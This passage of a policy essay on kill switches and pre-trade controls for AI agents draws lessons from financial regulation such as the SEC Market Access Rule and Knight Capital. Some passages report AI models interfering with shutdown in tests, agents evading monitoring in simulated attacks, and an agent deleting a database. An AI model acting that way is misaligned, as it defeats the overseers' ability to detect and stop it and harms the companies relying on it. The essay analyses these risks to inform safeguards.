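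The exercise is only indirect evidence about kill switches because it covered pre-trade controls. Kill switches could well be in worse condition. A limit on order size triggers during ordinary work, so staff find out if it is badly set. But a firm may go years without using its kill switch and, unless it runs drills, may discover a defect only in an emergency.

### How often monitoring catches a misbehaving agent

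A kill switch can only prevent harm that its monitoring detects. At Knight, detection was the easy part, since the exchange telephoned within about five minutes. Anthropic's published tests suggest that agents are much harder to catch when they hide what they are doing.

Axios reports that Anthropic said its monitoring caught 50% of malicious behaviour. The results for the 40 simulated attacks mentioned earlier, each run ten times, make this less reassuring. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time, 12 between one and nine times, and 20 never. It therefore caught the attack in between 92 and 188 of the 400 runs, or 23% to 47%. If the 50% figure describes the same test, it presumably means that the monitoring caught half of the attacks at least once in ten runs.

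The lower range matters to deployers because an agent needs to escape detection only once to wipe a database. Even a perfect, instantaneous kill switch would have stopped fewer than half of those runs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed only some of them.

These figures probably understate how well monitoring would catch unintentional errors. An agent that mistakenly pays the same supplier 500 times does not try to hide it, so a simple count of payments would reveal the fault. A company can reasonably trust a kill switch more against runaway loops than against sabotage or theft.

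In tests, some AI models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down. Stopping such a model requires both detection and a kill switch that works through systems the model can't change.

### One layer among several

Some critics argue that kill switches are the wrong thing to rely on. *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by Smith (2026), calls the kill switch "dead" but considers containment still viable.

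Many of the worst actions finish before anyone can use a kill switch. PocketOS's agent, for example, deleted a database in nine seconds. Stopping an agent afterward can't recall an e-mail or return stolen data. Axios also reports that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". It adds that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

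The usual reply is that nobody should rely on the switch alone. AI companies are combining it with software that detects suspicious behaviour and with ways to cut off the resources an agent needs. How much the switch adds depends on which other controls are in place.

Suppose a faulty payment agent loses 2,000 euros a minute. If monitoring detects the fault, staff stop the agent after ten minutes, when it has lost 20,000 euros. If monitoring misses it, the agent runs for an eight-hour day and loses 960,000 euros, unless a hard daily limit of 50,000 euros stops it first. The table gives the average loss if monitoring detects half of such faults.

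| | No kill switch | Kill switch |
|---|---|---|
| No daily limit | 960,000 euros | 490,000 euros |
| Daily limit of 50,000 euros | 50,000 euros | 35,000 euros |

By itself, the switch roughly halves the average loss, while the limit cuts it by about 95%. The critics are right to put the limit first, at least for an agent whose actions can be measured against one. But adding the switch to the limit saves another 15,000 euros per incident, which may easily justify it. The switch matters more when no good limit exists. Stopping an agent that answers customers by e-mail, for example, may be the only way to keep a wrong answer from reaching the next thousand people.

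The example also assumes that the limit works. At Goldman, the price checks were too wide and the capital calculation was incomplete, and nobody discovered either flaw from the controls themselves. One reason to have a second way to stop the system is to guard against mistakes in the first, provided the same error can't disable both.

### A guardrail for a whole market of agents

A kill switch at each firm won't help if many agents do the same damaging thing while each stays within its own limits. In June, Breeden raised the possibility that trading agents could respond alike to the same prompt or trigger and amplify a fall in prices, which would test whether the financial system as a whole could contain them. The Bank of England, Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulations to find out which features of an agent's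 design lead to herding. Breeden suggested this work could also explore whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

Breeden posed this as a question, and research on circuit breakers suggests why it is hard to answer. Existing circuit breakers stop a falling market whether people or machines are selling, so a guardrail for AI would have to act earlier or stop only the AI. Acting earlier risks repeating China's experience, where the triggers were so tight that they closed the market twice in a week. Agents trained on past data might also anticipate a halt better than people do and sell sooner.

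Stopping only AI trading would require exchanges to know which orders come from AI. India's IDs for retail algorithms are a step in that direction. Blocking AI orders could also remove buyers along with sellers. In almost every group of securities that the MWCB Working Group examined, the five most active trading firms accounted for a larger share of trading in the auctions that reopened the market in March 2020 than in regular opening auctions. If firms like these come to depend on AI, blocking AI orders might remove the trading that the market needs in order to recover.

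Agents outside finance share no exchange that could halt them all. The closest equivalent is the provider of a widely used model, which could suspend it for every customer at once. That would stop a fault shared by many companies' agents, but it would also stop every agent that was working properly, including those that renew prescriptions. The provider also has no measure like a share index to use in deciding when to act. It would have to infer from scattered reports, many from customers with little reason to publicise their failures, that thousands of agents were making the same mistake.

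## Rules that bind every competitor

By late 2009, about 38% of American share trading came from firms whose orders reached the market without any check by their broker. A broker that insisted on checking orders risked losing those customers to one that didn't. In November 2010 the SEC banned the practice for all brokers. Companies that deploy AI agents face similar pressure to leave out controls, but few are under any comparable rule.

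### How unchecked access spread

Only members can send orders to an American exchange, and each order carries the member's identifier. A member broker could let a customer trade under its identifier. Normally the customer's orders still passed through the broker's systems, where software could reject them. With "naked" access, they went directly to the exchange without being checked on the way. The broker remained legally responsible for these orders, but the SEC pointed out in the Federal Register that the broker might not know about them and could not stop them. Some brokers relied only on the customer's assurance that it had suitable controls.

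Fast trading firms wanted naked access because it skipped checks that take time. Brokers gained too, because exchanges charge lower fees to members with high trading volumes, and one busy customer could be enough to qualify a broker for a lower rate. *"Naked access" now 38 pct of U.S. trading* reports an estimate by the consultancy Aite Group that the practice grew from 9% of trading in 2005 to 38% in 2009, while checked access of the same kind grew only slightly. The true share is uncertain, and Lime Brokerage, which opposed naked access, put it between 10% and 38%.

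Wedbush Morgan and Penson Financial offered naked access, while Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan offered only checked access. The SEC worried that brokers like Goldman and JPMorgan could be "compelled by competitive and economic pressures" to offer naked access too. Such brokers were in the same position as the company in the two-firm example that waits while its rival deploys.

Firms also removed checks on their own staff. The Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010) describes how the futures broker MF Global removed trading limits from its systems to make them faster. In February 2008, one of its traders lost $141.5 million using a terminal meant for major customers' business.

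### What the checks cost in speed

Lee, in *Land of Sponsored Access*, gives typical times for the main routes to an exchange. A microsecond is a millionth of a second.

| Route | Typical time in microseconds |
|---|---|
| Through the broker's own systems | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| From a server beside the exchange, with checks | 550 to 750 |
| Unchecked | 250 to 350 |

Naked access took about half as long as the fastest route with checks. The checks took 5 to 10 microseconds each and only about 125 microseconds together, so most of the difference presumably came from the extra equipment that orders had to pass through.

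Even so, trading firms often win races by only 5 to 10 microseconds, so a single check could decide a race if only one of the two firms had to run it.

Reports sent to a broker after each trade arrive too late to stop a fast malfunction. Supporters of naked access argued that brokers received these reports and investigated such customers beforehand, and that the customers had sophisticated checks of their own. In the SEC's example, a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the algorithm has sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The Chicago Fed describes a real case from 2003 in which an employee who didn't work with algorithms switched one on and made a trading firm insolvent in 16 seconds. The firm took 47 minutes to realise this and call its clearing bank, which hadn't noticed either.

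### How the rule removed the advantage

All five SEC commissioners voted for the Market Access Rule, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC Scraps Naked Access*. Every order to an exchange has to come from a broker, and every broker now has to check orders first, so a trading firm can't escape the checks by changing brokers. The checks also delay its rivals, which in the two-firm example amounts to removing the 14 that a company could earn by going first.

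The SEC also had fewer firms to supervise this way. It counted about 1,375 brokers with market access, whereas the Chicago Fed cites an estimate of 20,000 trading firms in the United States. Brokers that clear their customers' trades also have a reason to check those trades properly, because they must pay if the customer can't.

The SEC's first draft would not have required checks on orders that some private trading venues accept directly from firms that aren't brokers. After several commenters pointed this out, the SEC made the venues' operators responsible for checking those orders.

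The rule also covers trades that brokers make for themselves. Otherwise, brokers could have avoided the checks while trading against customers who had to accept them. Flanagan (2011) reports in *Market Access Rule Debated* that Adam Afshar, who ran an automated trading firm, still feared a "two-tier market" in which brokers trade faster than their customers. His objection has some force, because a broker's own orders don't have to pass through another company's systems. A customer can remove the disadvantage by becoming a broker, but that is expensive and the customer would still be bound by the same rule.

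Some brokers wanted the exchanges to run the checks instead, which would have treated all orders on an exchange alike. The SEC allowed brokers to use tools supplied by exchanges but kept brokers, who decide who gets into the market, responsible for the checks.

Other commenters warned that slower orders would reduce liquidity, the ease with which investors can trade without moving the price. The SEC agreed that this was likely but considered the checks worthwhile anyway. *Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) found that the checks increased liquidity. They drove out some strategies that depended on speed, but those strategies had often made money by trading at out-of-date prices before the firms offering those prices could change them. With more time to update their prices, these firms lost less and could offer better ones, so investors paid less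 to trade.

That study is about trading costs, and the evidence on accidents is much weaker. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that is often sceptical of regulation, rightly criticised the SEC for not measuring any of the expected benefits or discussing whether checked trading was safer. The SEC had striking examples, such as the day in September 2008 when one firm's mistaken orders sent Google's shares down by as much as 93%, but it didn't compare accident rates with and without checks. Knight Capital's disaster came a year after most of the rule took effect. The rule stopped brokers from competing by dropping checks, but nobody knows how many failures it has prevented.

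### The chief executive's certificate

The rule requires each broker to review its controls yearly and keep a written description of them. The chief executive must also sign a yearly certificate. Several commenters wanted the chief risk officer, another executive or an outside firm to sign it instead. The SEC refused because it wanted the most senior person to be responsible, and estimated that certification would take five hours of the chief executive's time a year. One commenter replied that few chief executives understand automated controls, so firms would have to hire a consultant for $500,000 to $1 million a year.

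Knight's chief executive signed such a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the firm's trading disaster. According to the SEC, it certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed, but still treated it as a violation. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements, and their report contained a similar error.

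The work behind the wording mattered more than the wording itself. Knight's September 2011 written description of its controls omitted its electronic trading group, a major source of its orders. The next draft, in January 2012, omitted the market-making desk responsible for the test-data loss three months earlier, and staff didn't add the desk until July. The chief executive knew before signing that the document was unfinished. Staff also disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate the controls or just confirm that they existed.

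A company with AI agents could easily make the same mistake. Its description should start with a list of every agent and every credential an agent can use, because nobody will review the controls on an agent that isn't on the list. The certificate should also depend on tests. For example, the chief executive could ask when someone last tried to make a payment above the agent's limit, and what happened. Someone with no technical knowledge can understand the answer, and a vague statement about "processes" would not be adequate.

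### Responsibility for bought-in systems

Brokers that buy software to check customers' orders are still responsible for it, even when an exchange developed it. European trading firms are likewise responsible for the algorithms they buy. Brokers can't use software from the customer whose orders it checks, because the customer would then be policing itself.

A company that buys both an agent and its checks from one provider has a weaker version of the same problem. The provider wants the agent to be safe but also useful to customers, and frequent blocks make it less useful. This is another reason for the company to run the most important checks itself.

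The rule lets a broker hand certain compliance checks, but not the financial limits, to another registered broker that knows the final customer better. The two need a written contract, and the first broker must keep reviewing the other's work. A company could similarly rely on the provider to detect hidden instructions in documents while keeping control of the spending limit.

### Regulation AT

The CFTC tried to go further with derivatives trading and failed. In 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), which would have required risk controls at the trading firm, its clearing broker and the exchange. Some firms that traded only for themselves would have had to register for the first time. Firms would also have had to test their algorithms, report on their controls every year and keep their source code available for government inspection.

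The source code provision drew the strongest opposition. A trading firm's code may be its most valuable secret, and officials could have inspected it without a subpoena, which a firm can challenge in court. Firms also feared that hackers might steal the code from the government. Others objected to the cost, to overlapping controls and to a definition of algorithmic trading that could have covered many small traders.

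The CFTC revised the proposal in November 2016, reducing the three levels of controls to two and limiting the main duties to firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day. Officials would have needed a subpoena or a special order approved by the commissioners to obtain source code. The changes didn't satisfy the opponents. J. Christopher Giancarlo, the commissioner who voted against the revised version, objected strongly to the source code provision and became the agency's acting chairman two months later.

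The CFTC withdrew the whole proposal in 2020 and adopted three principles for exchanges instead. Exchanges must make rules to prevent and reduce disruption from electronic trading, put all electronic orders through their own pre-trade controls, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Each exchange decides how to meet these requirements.

Futures traders therefore must still go through a gatekeeper, but they escaped the proposed federal duties to test algorithms and report on controls. Whether this has led to more failures is unclear. The CFTC might have adopted those duties if it had dropped its demand for source code early, though the industry also disliked much of the rest of the proposal. A government writing rules for AI agents could avoid a similar fight by asking for evidence that the limits work, which reveals much less than a model's code or weights.

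### What binds companies that deploy agents

The EU AI Act is the most ambitious law on the subject, but its main duties don't apply until December 2027. It classes an AI system as high-risk largely according to its use. An agent that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan would usually count, while one that pays invoices or trades shares would not. Companies that deploy high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. They must also suspend it if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU deferred them. The deferral gives companies more time to prepare, but it also lets those that haven't prepared keep their competitive advantage for another 16 months.

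Singapore published a framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026. It recommends limiting an agent's access in advance, keeping named people accountable, testing and monitoring the agent, and helping its users understand what it can do. These measures resemble the controls that trading firms must have, but are voluntary.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, held a consultation on AI in finance in June 2026. The FSB cannot bind companies, so its recommendations matter only if national regulators adopt them.

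The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU AI Act, but some states have their own AI laws, and general law also applies to an agent's actions. Under a uniform law that nearly every state has adopted, automated systems can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what they did. Consumer protection law bans deceptive practices whether a person or a machine carries them out. A Canadian tribunal applied similar reasoning in 2024, when it rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's incorrect advice about refunds.

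| Rule or guidance | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding from December 2027 | Providers and deployers in listed uses, such as hiring and credit |
| RTS 6 | Binding | European investment firms that trade by algorithm, with or without AI |
| Market Access Rule | Binding | American brokers with market access |
| CFTC principles | Binding | American futures exchanges |
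| American contract and consumer law | Binding | Most companies, whether or not they use agents |
| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | Organisations that deploy agents |
| Five-country security guidance | Voluntary | Organisations that build or use agents |
| FSB consultation | Not binding | Financial authorities and firms |

Outside finance and the high-risk uses, the binding rules mostly determine who pays after an agent causes harm. They rarely require a particular check before it acts, so little restrains a company that underestimates the risk.

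### Small firms, dated rules and rivals abroad

Cost was one of the main objections to the Market Access Rule. The SEC estimated that brokers would spend an average of about $83,000 each to set up the controls and $82,000 a year to maintain them, or about $113 million a year for all brokers. Three commenters estimated that the technology alone would cost from $500,000 to more than $2 million a year. The SEC replied that its figure was an average and that most brokers already had nearly everything they needed.

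On the SEC's figures, Knight's loss would have paid for the whole industry's controls for about four years. If every broker instead spent $1 million a year, the industry's annual cost would be about $1.4 billion, and the rule would have to prevent three losses the size of Knight's every year to pay for itself, ignoring any harm to others. The SEC's estimate is probably closer for a typical broker, because the firms that complained presumably had the most to build.

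The SEC admitted that the rule could push some small brokers out of business, but it didn't exempt them. A small firm can do as much damage as a large one if its computer can send unlimited orders. The same is true of AI agents, so a fair exemption would depend on what the agent can do, not on how many employees the company has. A company whose agent can spend no more than 500 euros a month hardly needs an annual review, but a five-person company whose agent can access thousands of customers' records probably does.

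Rules can also become outdated. The Market Access Rule has lasted partly because it sets no figures and requires only that controls be "reasonably designed". But that flexibility let Knight's staff conclude that they complied without considering whether the order router might fail. More specific rules are harder to misread but may miss new technology. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, for instance, depends little on whether a system can act without approval, which is what makes an invoice agent dangerous. A sensible compromise is to put lasting duties in law, such as checking every payment before it leaves, and let a regulator update the details.

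The Chicago Fed warned that limits in one country might drive trading firms to another with weaker controls. The risk depends on where the check happens. A foreign firm trading on an American exchange must still go through a broker, so moving its office doesn't avoid the check. Europe already banned naked access in 2009, while American brokers were offering it.

If European banks had to check every payment by an agent, a foreign company's agent would face the same check when it paid from a European account. A rule for European model developers would be easier to escape, because a company could choose a foreign model. To prevent this, the EU AI Act also covers some foreign companies whose systems produce results for use in the EU, but regulators may struggle to enforce it against a company with no office or assets there.

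### Who could be the gatekeeper for agents

A broker can check orders because they have to pass through it and it can refuse them, and the law holds it responsible if it doesn't check them. No single company is in that position for everything an agent does, but several kinds of company could each check part of it.

| Possible gatekeeper | What it could stop | What it doesn't know | How a company could avoid it |
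|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Dangerous requests from its own models | Whether an invoice is genuine or a deletion is authorised | Run a downloadable model itself |
| Bank or payment network | Payments that are too large, too frequent or to unapproved recipients | What the company told the agent to buy | Use another means of payment |
| Cloud platform | Deletion of data and changes to live systems | Whether the customer wants the deletion | Run its own servers |
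| Insurer | Nothing directly, but it can refuse cover | What the agent is doing at any moment | Go without insurance |

Banks and payment networks are the closest equivalent to brokers. They already refuse suspicious payments, and a payment has an amount and a recipient that software can check. A law could require them to give each agent its own credential with a total spending limit, and to refuse any payment that would exceed it. The company would choose the limit within a range the bank allows, much as a broker sets a limit for each customer. The limit wouldn't stop an agent from buying the wrong thing, but it would cap the loss. The law would have to cover every common way to pay, or companies would move their agents to any method it left out, much as traders could have used the private venues missing from the SEC's first draft.

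Cloud platforms could do something similar for stored data. After an agent deleted PocketOS's database, the hosting company Railway extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to requests sent by programs. If every large platform had to delay deletions by default, none would lose customers over the slight inconvenience. Customers who have to delete data immediately, perhaps for privacy reasons, would need an exception that an agent couldn't use by itself.

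Model providers see more of an agent's work than banks do, including its instructions, so they are better able to notice an attack or a plan to break into another company. They are less suited to enforcing a customer's spending rules, which they may not know. A duty on providers would also not cover companies that run downloadable models on their own computers.

Insurers could require limits, tests and separate backups before they cover an agent, or charge more when a company lacks them. Managers would then see an expected loss they might otherwise ignore. But insurance for an agent's mistakes is optional for most companies, so a careless company could go without it. Making insurance compulsory for agents with access to large sums or sensitive records would close that gap, although insurers would need better data on failures to set sensible prices.

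Gatekeepers also compete with each other. An insurer can win customers by asking fewer questions, and a cloud platform by making deletion quicker, just as brokers won customers by dropping their checks. A voluntary agreement among gatekeepers would therefore be fragile, so the duty needs to apply to all of them.

Many other actions have no gatekeeper well placed to check them. An e-mail provider can limit how many messages an agent sends, but it can't tell whether the company owes a refund that the agent promises. For actions like these, the law would have to put the duty to check on the deployer, and regulators would have to supervise far more companies than the SEC did when it made brokers responsible.
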